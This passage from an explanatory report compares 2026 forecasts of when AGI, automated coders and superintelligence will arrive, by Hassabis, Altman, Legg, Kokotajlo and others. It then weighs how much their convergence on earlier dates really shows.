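Hassabis estimated in New Delhi that AGI was five years away, and in October that it was two or three years away. The estimates were eight months apart, so taken literally, his predicted date moved 16 to 28 months earlier. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By this Legg means, roughly, AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

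| When (2026) | Who | What the estimate dates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Lifland and Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | Mid-2029, if progress held at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| 19 February | Altman | Early versions of superintelligence | "May be" by February 2028 |
| 19 February | Hassabis | AGI | "Maybe" by February 2031 |
| 2 April | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028; previously late 2029 |
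| May | Hassabis | AGI | 2029 or 2030 |
| August | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| October | Hassabis | AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| November | Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| 25 November | Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Every forecaster in this section who revised a date in these months moved it earlier, towards Altman's. Some still disagreed with him. Hassabis's October range for AGI begins eight months after the date Altman's forecast literally gives for early superintelligence, and Patel's date for superintelligence could be nearly three years after Altman's. Legg gave an earlier date than Altman, but for a much easier milestone.

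The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the AI Futures Project, Davidson and several of the people Mowshowitz discusses were all reacting to the same METR report. If METR has mistaken a delayed benefit of reinforcement learning for AI improving itself, these forecasts are probably all too early. The forecasters also all follow AI closely enough to publish predictions about it, and LeCun, who follows it just as closely, was still dismissing the idea of an AI takeover in October.

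The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. OpenAI had already paused training once by then, and Altman later called for limits on self-improvement. If the laboratories adopt such limits, superintelligence could arrive well after 2028 even if Altman was right about the trajectory, and he would be partly responsible for the delay.
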